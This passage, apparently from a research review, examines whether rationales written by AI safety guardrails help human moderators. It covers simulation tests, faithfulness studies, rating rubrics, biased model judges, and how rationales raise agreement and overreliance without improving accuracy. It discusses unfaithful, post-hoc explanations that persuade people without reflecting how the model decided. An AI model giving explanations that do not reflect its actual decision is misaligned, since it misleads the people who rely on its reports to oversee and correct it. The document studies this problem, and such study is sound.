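Ordinary readers can take part in another test, called simulation. They see a text, the guardrail's label and an altered version of the text, and predict how the guardrail will label the altered version. Then they see the rationale and predict again. If the rationale describes how the guardrail decides, their predictions should improve.

One example is the guardrail that reacts to "kill" near "child". Readers learn that it flagged the Linux question and must predict its label for "Frost may kill the child's tomato plants". The guardrail flags that sentence too, so the correct prediction is "unsafe". Here are invented results for 100 readers per row.

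| Rationale shown | Correct predictions | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | – |
| "The words 'kill' and 'child' appear close together." | 80 | +60 | 75% |
| "The mention of Linux is a thin disguise for a request about violence against a minor." | 12 | −8 | −10% |

The last column divides the gain by the most that readers could have gained:

(accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

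For the first rationale, that is (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75. Without a rationale, most readers expect a sensible guardrail to allow a sentence about tomatoes. The remark about the two words corrects that expectation, while the disguise story makes readers' predictions slightly less accurate.

A real test needs many altered texts, and the guardrail should label some of them safe, or readers could score well by always answering "unsafe". It should also include texts the guardrail gets wrong, or readers could predict its labels just by working out the correct ones themselves. A vague rationale such as "this violates the policy" may not let readers predict anything. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore measures how widely an explanation applies to new inputs, as well as how often predictions based on it are right.

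Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test on people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* After seeing the explanations, participants were much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. The 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though seeing each question a second time may account for some of that rise.

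Some explanations misled the volunteers. In one example, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred from this that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

AI judges gained far more. Across Hong and Roth's wider set of tests, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The AI judges could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from declining less often. On the questions the volunteers also saw, the AI judge and the volunteer made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. A developer who tests rationales on AI judges therefore can't assume the result will hold for annotators.

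Explanations that GPT-4 and the other models wrote after answering helped the AI judges slightly more than reasoning they wrote beforehand. So ThinkGuard's critique may still help predict its labels, even though ThinkGuard writes the critique last.

### What a better prediction proves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is the most encouraging of the recent studies. It tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly predictions about people from a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease. With explanations, five AI predictors achieved between 11.0% and 36.5% of their possible gain, compared with about 5% for Hong and Roth's volunteers.

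The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These replacements worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 models, the predictors achieved 35.9% of the possible gain with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In the other four model families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. But explanations from a model with no access to the original decision still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because different models rely on similar facts.

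A simulation study, in which readers predict a guardrail's labels, should therefore include rationales by another model that gave the same label. If these help readers as much as the guardrail's own rationales do, the guardrail's rationales may describe sensible criteria that the guardrail happens to share, without revealing anything about how it decided.

The explanations helped on average, but between about 6% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The benefit also varied by subject, from 42.8% of the possible gain on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Moderation often involves moral judgment, so the lower figure may be closer to what we should expect from guardrails.

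There's no settled evidence that better models give more faithful explanations. In this study, faithfulness rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. The researchers also argue that an older kind of test is becoming less useful. It gives a model a misleading hint and checks whether the explanation mentions using it, but newer models seldom follow the hints. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

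### Verdicts that survive new reasoning

The most direct evidence about guardrails comes from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, where Dongbin Na argues that a reasoning guardrail reaches its verdict before writing its justification. Na had a guardrail regenerate its reasoning several times for each input and took a majority vote of the verdicts. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs.

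Na also looked at the guardrail's hidden states, the numbers inside the model as it writes each token. Na trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the verdict from the hidden state just before the guardrail gave it, then applied the probe to earlier states. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guardrail had fixed its verdict before it wrote the reasoning.

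The resampling result doesn't establish this, because verdicts would be stable whether good reasoning determined them or the reasoning had no effect. For example, a guardrail might write "a child process is a program" every time it sees the Linux question, and answer "safe" every time because of that sentence.

A majority vote also hides some of the variation. If 20% of reasoning chains lead to a different verdict, a vote of five chains will differ from the usual verdict less than 6% of the time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing individual chains. With a guardrail that handles both text and images, two chains for the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, so the verdicts were stable, at least for text.

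Differences in the reasoning must have caused most of the few changes in verdict. The input was the same each time, and once this guardrail had written its reasoning, it gave nearly every verdict a probability close to 0 or 1, so chance at the final step can't explain many of the changes. The 2.5% is better read as a minimum for how often the reasoning matters, because it leaves out every case in which the guardrail needed its reasoning but wrote much the same thing each time.

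The probe's results are only suggestive. Values for individual texts could have risen or fallen while the average stayed at 0.67. The probe was also no more confident just before the verdict, when a reasoning guardrail's own probabilities tend to be extreme, so it may be insensitive. A similar guardrail moved towards "unsafe" only as it reasoned in at least one case, a safe message that Chegini and colleagues tracked token by token.

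A readable verdict does not show how the model reached it, either. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) examined models that process images and text, and found that a model's hidden state predicted the model's own verdict more accurately than it predicted the correct label. The researchers also found places inside the models where they could influence the verdict, but they caution that they did not trace every step by which information reached it.

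Na's idea that the guardrail decides before it reasons may still be right. It fits the finding that training on labels alone gave the same accuracy as training with reasoning, although a model trained only on labels may reach its verdicts differently. Na resampled the reasoning but did not edit it. Editing would be a stronger test, because the guardrail would have to continue from reasoning it wouldn't have written itself. If researchers reversed the key step and removed everything after it, and the guardrail still gave its original verdict, that would be much stronger evidence that it had already decided.

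### LR-Guard's reconstructed reasoning

Some newer guardrails don't write out their reasoning. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained CoLaGuard on written rationales and gradually replaced them with internal steps that nobody can read, so an annotator gets only a label. The model roughly matched GuardReasoner's accuracy and was 12.9 times as fast.

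In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tried to keep the guardrail fast while also offering an explanation. They started with a teacher model that writes three passages about each prompt: the best case that it's safe, the best case that it's unsafe, and a comparison of the two. Their guardrail, LR-Guard, replaces the passages with 32 learned tokens, eight for each case and 16 for the comparison. It processes these tokens together with the prompt in a single pass and then gives its label. On one test, it labelled a prompt in about half a second, while the teacher took nearly ten seconds.

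If someone asks for the reasoning, a second component writes the three passages from what the model has stored about the prompt and the slots. The passages are written after the decision and don't feed back into it, so editing them couldn't change the label. They might still report what happened in the slots, and Islam and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence about whether they do.

The researchers first compared the reconstructed passages with the teacher's and found a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. But similarity to another model's text doesn't show an auditor why LR-Guard made its own decision. The component that writes the passages can also use the prompt, so it may have learned to predict the teacher's text without getting much from the slots. The researchers could have tested this by training the same component without the slots and comparing the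 scores.

Next, they tested whether the slots affect the label by replacing the internal activity in all 32 slots with activity from another prompt that LR-Guard had labelled correctly. LR-Guard's confidence in the right answer generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label. This is good evidence that the slots influence the decision. Na's work doesn't include this kind of intervention.

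The experiment doesn't show that the slots contain the reasoning in the reconstructed passages. The replacement activity came from a different prompt, so any argument in it would have been about something else. If LR-Guard depended on an argument about the current prompt, the replacement should have lowered its confidence somewhat, but confidence rose. The slots may mostly carry a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers also replaced the activity in the slots for all three passages at once, so we can't tell whether the slots for the comparison do any comparing. They could learn more by changing one group at a time and checking whether the label and the matching passage change together.

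Finally, one annotator read the reconstructed passages for 100 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. The annotator judged that the safe case kept the teacher's meaning in 89% of examples, the unsafe case in 95%, the comparison in 84%, and all three in 72%. The comparison matched LR-Guard's label in 85%. We can't tell from one annotator whether other people would have agreed, and with only 100 examples, the true rate of matching the label could be from about 77% to 91%.

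In about one case in seven, a person who asked LR-Guard for its reasoning would read a comparison that favoured the label it hadn't chosen. Training may contribute to this, because the researchers stopped LR-Guard from imitating the teacher's label when the teacher was wrong, but don't mention stopping it from reconstructing the teacher's text. In the other 85% of cases, the text and label agreed, but the annotator couldn't tell whether the slots had worked as the text described. The annotator also didn't use the passages to label anything, so the exercise didn't measure whether they helped people label correctly.

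LR-Guard also lists the words it classifies as unsafe, and these would be easier to test. Islam and colleagues compared them with reference annotations, which shows whether LR-Guard lists the expected words. Replacing the listed words and running the guardrail again would show whether they affected the label.

### When an unfaithful rationale is good enough

A moderator who doesn't know Linux could learn what a child process is from a ThinkGuard critique or an LR-Guard reconstruction, even if the text doesn't show why the guardrail decided as it did. LR-Guard's best case for the unlikely reading might be especially helpful, because the moderator may not have considered that reading.

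This works only if the moderator can check the rationale against the post and the policy, and treats it as a comment on the post. A moderator who assumes the rationale shows how the guardrail decided can be misled, for instance into accepting a label because the guardrail seems to have considered and rejected the harmless reading. LR-Guard's passages always give that impression, because it reconstructs a case for each side whether or not those arguments affected its decision.

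Anyone who wants to understand or repair the guardrail needs a faithful rationale. Suppose a company finds that the rationales for many false alarms cite the rule on violence against minors, and it rewrites the rule to exclude computing terms. If the guardrail flagged those posts because "kill" appeared near "child", the false alarms will continue. The company may also tell a user who appeals that their post broke a rule that played no part in the decision.

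## Whether ratings of a rationale predict that it helps

When guardrail developers test rationales on people, they usually ask them to rate the text, for example on whether a rationale agrees with its label or whether its reasoning is sound. Collecting ratings is much easier than measuring how rationales change people's labels, but there is little evidence that the highest-rated rationales help annotators most.

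### What developers ask people to rate

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guardrail called ARBITER. Like LR-Guard's teacher model, ARBITER writes a case for each label and then a deliberation to choose between them. It then names the winning case and gives its label. Two annotators independently read this reasoning for 100 safe and 100 unsafe test prompts.

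| What the annotators checked | Annotator 1: yes | Annotator 2: yes | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three passages do their jobs | 84.5% | 85.0% | 95.5% | 0.826 |
| The deliberation agrees with the named winner | 85.0% | 84.5% | 97.5% | 0.903 |
| The deliberation agrees with the guardrail's label | 85.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| The deliberation agrees with the gold label | 79.5% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 0.923 |

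Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each randomly said yes to about 85% of the prompts would agree on about 74% of them. On the question in the first row, the annotators agreed on 95.5%, so their agreement corrected for chance is (0.955 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.83.

Agreement this high isn't surprising, because the questions are mostly about which side a passage takes. Still, in about 15% of cases, a moderator would have read a deliberation that didn't support the label next to it. The labels also seem to be more accurate than the deliberations. ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that about 86% of its labels were right, while only about 80% of the deliberations in the sample reached the right answer.

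Islam and colleagues use "reasoning correctness" to mean agreement with the gold label, so a deliberation that reached the right label through a bad argument would count as correct.

The human check in *AdaGuard* is further removed from annotators, because the one person who did it read training material and none of AdaGuard's own output. Its developers, at Capital One, had one model write reasoning for their training data and another, GPT-OSS-120B, score that reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with 4 as the pass mark. The person then scored a sample of the same reasoning to see whether GPT-OSS-120B's passes and fails matched a human's. The paper describes a sample of 100 but reports results for 82.

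The evaluator and the person agreed on 85.4% to 92.7% of the examples, depending on the criterion. The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that is more reliable than kappa when nearly everything passes. The paper's accuracy, F1 and AC1 figures together imply the following counts.

| Criterion | Both passed it | Both failed it | They disagreed | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
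| Logic | 70 | 2 | 10 | 0.855 |
| Informativeness | 67 | 3 | 12 | 0.818 |
| Policy structure | 71 | 4 | 7 | 0.898 |
| Policy boundaries | 68 | 2 | 12 | 0.822 |
| Final response correctness | 73 | 3 | 6 | 0.915 |

Of the 14 examples that at least one of the two failed on policy boundaries, both failed only two. They agreed that most of the reasoning was good but mostly disagreed about which was bad. A company that wants an automated evaluator to catch bad rationales needs agreement about the bad ones, which an AC1 of 0.822 doesn't show.

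Neither exercise asked anyone to label a prompt with the help of the reasoning, so neither can show whether the reasoning improves people's decisions.

### High ratings without better labels

Rationales can get a high average rating and still make annotators less accurate, because usefulness depends heavily on the few items where annotators might change their minds. Suppose a guardrail labels 90 of 100 posts correctly. Annotators who see only the labels accept 86 of the 90 correct ones and overrule 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so they judge 91 posts correctly. With rationales, they accept 87 of the correct labels but overrule only 2 of the wrong ones, so they judge 89 correctly, and the rationales' usefulness is minus 2 percentage points. If raters give every rationale for a correct label 5 out of 5 and every rationale for a wrong label 4, the average rating is still 4.9.

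Real studies have found similar gaps. Wang and colleagues' raters scored GPT-3's explanations highly for quality, including misleading ones. Workers in *BiasX* and the Snapchat moderators also spoke well of explanations that improved their accuracy little or not at all. People may be able to tell which explanations are easy to use, but not whether their own decisions have improved.

### Opinions before and after seeing explanations

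People's opinions of explanations in general can also change sharply once they see some. *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 15 AI researchers about explanations of why a text is abusive. They first rated, on five-point scales, how useful and how trustworthy a system that explains its classifications would be, compared with one that only classifies.

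Participants then did the task whose effect the researchers wanted to measure, which the paper calls the treatment. They had an hour to work through as many as they could of 70 texts, each with up to four explanations. One was a reference explanation based on human annotations. If a participant thought it was good, they judged how closely three explanations by language models matched its meaning. After the treatment, participants rated usefulness and trustworthiness again.

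Usefulness ratings fell by an average of 47.78%, which would take a score of 4.5 down to about 2.3. Trustworthiness ratings fell by 64.32%, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Participants started with middling trust, so a fall that large should have left most of them at the bottom of the scale, yet the paper gives the share who chose the lowest score as only "above 30%".

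The language models, such as FLAN-T5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, were also weak by today's standards. The second set of questions no longer asked participants to compare the system with one that gives only a classification. There was no control group, so reading abusive texts for an hour may itself have lowered the scores.

The survey therefore shows that people who like the idea of explanations may be less enthusiastic about real ones. It can't show whether low-rated explanations fail to help, because Di Bonaventura and colleagues never measured whether participants classified texts more accurately when given explanations. Even the worst-rated explanations might have helped a reader notice something they had missed.

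When the researchers asked what makes an explanation good, 11 of the 15 experts said it should fit human reasoning, and three said it should reflect the model's. So most of them wanted help with their own judgment, which ratings don't measure.

### Whether models can replace human raters

Paying people to rate thousands of rationales is expensive, so developers often use automatic scores. The simplest compare an explanation with a reference text. In the expert survey, BERTScore, which compares meanings, ranked the language models much as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.91 on two datasets. The correlations for BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, were 0.27 and 0.11. But the experts had also judged similarity to a reference, so BERTScore's agreement with them is weak evidence that it can identify helpful explanations. They had also rejected 38.55% of the reference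 explanations as poor.

Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, learn from people's preferences to score any text without comparing it to a reference. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, suspected that these models would score good explanations of offensive posts too low, because such explanations sometimes have to spell out a stereotype.

The researchers had four language models explain 30,899 social media posts three times each. For one explanation, the model saw only the post. For another, it also saw a label showing whether people had judged the post offensive, and for a third, it also saw people's notes on the group and the stereotype involved. On offensive posts, the reward models ArmoRM and URM scored the explanation written with the notes higher than the one written with only the label just 28% and 23% of the time, respectively.

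The researchers also rewrote some explanations to remove the stereotypes, and ArmoRM's scores rose by an average of 37%. In one example, the original explained which stereotypes about Black people a joke relied on, while the rewrite said only that the joke "can invoke racial stereotypes". The rewrite was also less than half as long, which may explain part of its higher score.

Crowdworkers had a slight preference in the opposite direction when they ranked the explanations of 200 posts by how well each captured what was offensive and why. For offensive posts, they preferred the explanation written with the stereotype notes to the one written with only the offensiveness label 59% of the time. The researchers had discarded 257 of the 600 responses as careless.

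These results are good evidence that the two reward models penalise explicit language, but an explicit explanation can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a Hmong American customer describes a post office clerk who pushed Chinese New Year stamps on them. The explanation written with the stereotype notes accuses the customer's post of perpetuating stereotypes about Asian people, when the customer was complaining about being stereotyped. A rater who rewarded explicitness would score that explanation too highly.

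Vecchi and colleagues then built their own reward model, HARM, by reweighting ArmoRM's component scores. It put pairs of explanations in the expected order 73% to 87% of the time. But they had trained it to prefer explanations written with more information, and their crowdworkers shared that preference in only 55% to 61% of comparisons. HARM's accuracy therefore mostly shows that it learned the researchers' assumption about which explanations are better.

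A general language model can also act as a judge and explain its scores, but irrelevant cues may influence it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to choose between two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases of the same content by the same model, so they differed little in quality. The researchers changed only the label giving each summary's source.

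Judge models that were shown false labels and then a correction changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. False labels alone hardly moved verdicts towards the summary they were meant to favour, so the judges may have been reacting more to the correction than to the labels.

Giving the judges a list of criteria didn't help, since they still changed their verdicts in 76% to 82% of cases. It also made them easier to sway with padding. Adding redundant sentences to one summary shifted verdicts towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points with the criteria and 4 to 11 points without them.

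Judges did improve when they had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes, without changing the notes. These judges changed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases. Part of the improvement may come from ties, because when no labels were shown, these judges declared a tie 82% to 94% of the time, while judges without criteria almost never did.

Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they tested only summaries, so their figures may not apply to guardrails. But a judge that receives the label "unsafe" before rating a rationale has a similar cue.

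AdaGuard's developers addressed a related problem in training. A model judge scores the guardrail's reasoning, and a high score can increase the reward for a correct label. The same formula, applied to penalties, would have halved the penalty for a wrong label with top-rated reasoning, so the developers prevented that reduction. They evidently expected some wrong labels to come with well-written reasoning.

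Models can therefore help to sort rationales, but their scores need checking against human ratings, especially for bad rationales. The main weakness of human ratings is that they may not predict usefulness, and even a model that reproduced them perfectly would have the same weakness.

### Writing a usable rubric

A rubric sets out what raters should look for and what each score means. Each question should cover one property. Vecchi and colleagues instead gave their model judges a single five-point scale that combined faithfulness, helpfulness, honesty and clarity, so a rationale that is clear but false has no obvious score. Each point on a scale also needs a description that raters can check against the text, because people will disagree about what "somewhat good" means.

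Raters should record their own label before they see the guardrail's label or rationale, because the rationale may otherwise shape the standard they use to judge it. Asking for their label first isn't enough if the rationale is already visible. In the *HARM* study, crowdworkers first said whether the post was offensive, but the explanations were already on the screen.

The sample should mix rationales for correct and incorrect labels, and raters should not be told which are which. It should also include bad reasons for correct labels. If nearly all the rationales in the sample are good, as in AdaGuard's check, a rater who approves every one will look reliable.

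In a short rubric along these lines, the rater reads the text and the policy, then records a label and the rule that decides it. The screen then shows the guardrail's label and rationale with the questions below. Before choosing a score, the rater copies out any faulty words, an idea borrowed from the judges that had to write notes first.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the quotations real? | At least one is not in the text | The words are there, but the cuts change their meaning | All are accurate, or there are none |
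| Does it describe the text correctly? | It gets a fact wrong that could change the label | It gets only a minor detail wrong | It makes no mistakes |
| Does it apply the rule as written? | The rule doesn't exist or doesn't cover this text | It leaves out a condition or exception that matters | It applies the rule correctly |
| Does the reason support the label? | It supports the opposite label | It supports neither label | It supports the label |

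Each question also needs a "can't tell" option, since someone who has never used Linux can't check a claim about child processes. The rubric has no question about faithfulness, because nobody can judge that by reading the rationale. Researchers who want to measure plausibility can add a separate question about how convincing the rationale is.

The four scores should stay separate because two rationales can have the same total when only one would help an annotator. For example, a rater who knows Linux might score two rationales for wrongly flagging the question about killing a child process. The first calls Linux "a thin disguise". It gets 2 for quotations, because it has none, and 2 for supporting its label, but 0 for describing the text and 0 for applying the rule. The second correctly defines a child process and then declares the request unsafe. It gets 2 for its quotation and 2 for its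 description, but 0 for applying the rule and 0 for supporting its label. Both total 4 out of 8, but only the second rationale's definition would help an annotator who doesn't know Linux.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are well suited to finding faults. Researchers can show that a guardrail invents quotations by finding one that isn't in the text, without the comparison group they would need to show that rationales help. A text search can catch most invented quotations, so raters can look for quotations that are accurate but misleading.

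Raters who can consult the policy can also spot when a rationale cites a nonexistent rule, ignores an exception or stretches a definition. A developer can use these findings to rewrite an ambiguous rule or correct the training data, although only further testing will show whether the labels improve.

Experts may notice problems that a developer didn't think to ask about. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked their 15 participants for the main error they had seen, four named faulty logic, three vagueness and two cultural bias, such as stereotypes in the explanations. A similarity score would not have identified any of these problems.

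The sample size needed depends on the fault. With 200 examples, Islam and colleagues could estimate the share of deliberations that didn't match their labels to within about 5 percentage points. Rare faults need many more examples. If a guardrail misreads its policy in one rationale out of 100, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing the fault entirely, and a sample of 82 has a 44% chance.

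## Whether more agreement means more correct labels

Rationales can bring annotators' labels closer to the guardrail's, and to one another's, without making them more accurate. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that rationales help, though it is tempting to report as evidence because researchers can measure both kinds without gold labels. An invented example with 100 items shows how misleading this can be.

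Suppose a guardrail labels 80 of 100 items correctly. Annotators who see only its labels follow it on 85% of the items it got right and 40% of the items it got wrong. Annotators who also see its rationales follow it on 95% of the items it got right and 80% of the items it got wrong. Every item is either safe or unsafe, so an annotator who overrules a wrong label gives the right one.

| What the annotator did | Label only | Label and rationale |
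|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct label | 68 | 76 |
| Overruled a correct label | 12 | 4 |
| Accepted a wrong label | 8 | 16 |
| Overruled a wrong label | 12 | 4 |

### Accuracy, agreement with the guardrail and overreliance

Three measures come straight from these counts:

accuracy = (correct labels accepted + wrong labels overruled) / all items

agreement with the guardrail = (correct labels accepted + wrong labels accepted) / all items

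overreliance = wrong labels accepted / all wrong labels

Accuracy is (68 + 12) / 100 = 80% with labels alone and (76 + 4) / 100 = 80% with rationales, so the rationales' usefulness is zero. Agreement with the guardrail rises from 76% to 92%, and overreliance doubles from 8/20 = 40% to 16/20 = 80%. (Palod and colleagues' "false trust" divides by the accepted labels instead, and rises from 8/76 = 11% to 16/92 = 17%.)

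The rationales stopped annotators from overruling eight correct labels, but also from correcting eight wrong ones. The two effects cancel out only because the guardrail is right 80% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and annotators followed it at the same rates, rationales would raise their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5%, though the guardrail alone would still be more accurate than annotators with or without rationales. If it were right 60% of the time, rationales would lower annotators' accuracy from 75% to 65%.

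Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found a similar trade-off in a real task. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and planted errors in some of the figures. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra effort made them accept more wrong figures and reject fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, barely different from the other workers' 66%.

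The workers, who saw no rationales, caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the annotation rules to recognise. This is relevant to guardrails because a guardrail that misapplies its policy makes the second kind of error. Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI a week earlier also accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did.

### Agreement between annotators

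Inter-annotator agreement rises in the 100-item example too. If each annotator follows the guardrail on a share *f* of items, two annotators who work separately give the same label when both follow it or both overrule it:

agreement = *f*² + (1 − *f*)²

With labels alone, this gives 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 on the items the guardrail got right and 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52 on the items it got wrong. Overall agreement is 0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.70. With rationales, it is 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.86.

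To correct these figures for chance with Cohen's kappa, researchers need to know how often the annotators would agree by luck. If the two annotators call shares *u*₁ and *u*₂ of the items unsafe, then

chance agreement = *u*₁*u*₂ + (1 − *u*₁)(1 − *u*₂)

Suppose half of the items are unsafe and errors are equally common in both directions. Each annotator then calls half of the items unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa rises from (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40 to (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. A developer who reported only kappa would seem to have much more reliable labels, even though each annotator makes as many mistakes as before.

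Those mistakes are also harder to remove. Companies often take the majority label of several annotators, which works well when annotators make different mistakes. With three annotators per item, the majority label in this example would be right 88% of the time with labels alone and 81.5% with rationales. Rationales concentrate the annotators' errors on the items where the guardrail is wrong, so when one annotator makes a mistake, the other two are less likely to outvote it.

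### Discrimination and the response criterion

An annotator who accepts more labels may have become better at recognising correct ones, or just more willing to accept labels in general. Signal detection theory, a model of how people tell signals from noise, measures the two changes separately.

Each guardrail label can be thought of as giving the annotator an impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions from correct labels form one bell curve, and those from wrong labels form another. Discrimination, *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. The annotator accepts a label if the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the response criterion, *c*.

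Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to people who receive advice from an AI:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of a guardrail's correct labels that annotators accept, and *F* is the share of its wrong labels that they accept, which measures overreliance. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones.

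With labels alone, *d*′ is *z*(0.85) − *z*(0.40) = 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29. With rationales, it falls to *z*(0.95) − *z*(0.80) = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. The criterion moves from −0.39 to −1.24, and a more negative value means that annotators accept labels more readily. The rationales have made annotators more willing to follow the guardrail and less able to distinguish its correct labels from its incorrect ones.

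The formulas give no finite result when an annotator accepts every correct label, because *z*(1) is infinite. A common fix, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of items. Accepting all 80 correct labels then counts as 80.5/81, or 99.4%.

Accuracy can rise even when *d*′ falls, as it did with the same rationales when the guardrail was right on 90 items. Unlike accuracy, *d*′ and overreliance don't improve just because the guardrail is usually right.

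### When rationales do help

Now suppose the rationales give annotators facts they were missing. They still accept 95% of the correct labels, but only 25% of the wrong ones. They accept 76 correct labels and overrule 15 wrong ones, so their accuracy is 91%.

| Measure | Label only | Persuasive rationales | Informative rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong labels accepted (overreliance) | 40% | 80% | 25% |
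| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Agreement with the guardrail | 76% | 92% | 81% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 70% | 86% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| *d*′ | 1.29 | 0.80 | 2.32 |
| *c* | −0.39 | −1.24 | −0.49 |

Kappa is almost the same for the rationales that help and the ones that only persuade, but agreement with the guardrail is higher for the ones that only persuade. Agreement with the guardrail could even fall while annotators' accuracy rises. If annotators still accepted 85% of the guardrail's correct labels but only 10% of its wrong ones, agreement would drop from 76% to 70% and accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%.

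The model's explanations of law-school questions in Cohen and colleagues' study had an effect like the one in the last column.

Berger and colleagues found less encouraging results when they reanalysed ten datasets of over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These averages imply a *d*′ of only about 0.4. The averages exclude cases where the person already agreed with the AI, so they aren't comparable with the rates in the 100-item example.

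Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 conditions. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how the explanations changed discrimination or the willingness to accept advice. But most of them were highlighted words, heatmaps or similar examples, so the finding may not apply to written arguments.

Written reasoning seemed to increase overreliance in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). When the AI's judgment was wrong, raters who saw it along with the AI's evidence and reasoning had about 54% lower odds of giving the right label than unassisted raters, a significant difference. Raters who saw only the wrong judgment did slightly worse than unassisted raters, but the difference wasn't significant. The tests compared each group with unassisted raters rather than with each other, so they don't establish how much of the harm came from the reasoning.

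### A study of political news

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement, confidence and changes of mind among 124 crowdworkers in the United States, who each classified three short news extracts as left, centre or right. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing GPT-4o's label with an explanation. Half read a one-sentence explanation, and the other half read a detailed one with three points.

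| | Before seeing GPT-4o's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference label | 47% | 47% |
| Agreed with GPT-4o | 61% | 72% |
| Agreement among participants (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Matched the reference label when GPT-4o did | 68% | 76% |
| Matched the reference label when GPT-4o did not | 26% | 18% |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, as kappa does, and works with more than two people. Both kinds of agreement rose, but the share of answers matching the reference labels stayed the same. If we treat those labels as correct, *d*′ went from about 0.35 to 0.25, a difference that could easily be chance, and *c* moved from −0.29 to −0.58. Participants became more willing to accept GPT-4o's answers but no better at choosing which ones to accept.

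The annotators' confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. The increase was 0.46 points when GPT-4o matched the reference label and 0.45 when it did not. Some of the increase may have come from rereading the extract, which can't be ruled out because no group answered twice without help.

Participants changed 37 of 186 answers after a detailed explanation and 14 of 186 after a brief one. The odds of switching were about three times as high with detailed explanations, although the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 6.9. With detailed explanations, 14 changes were towards the reference label and 14 were away from it. With brief ones, five were towards it and five were away. The remaining changes were from one non-matching answer to another, so the number of answers matching the reference label stayed the same with both kinds of explanation.

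The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanation length, because GPT-4o generated the two versions separately and gave different labels for eight of the 60 articles. The odds were still about 2.9 times as high without those articles. The bigger limitation is that every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show the effect of GPT-4o's label alone.

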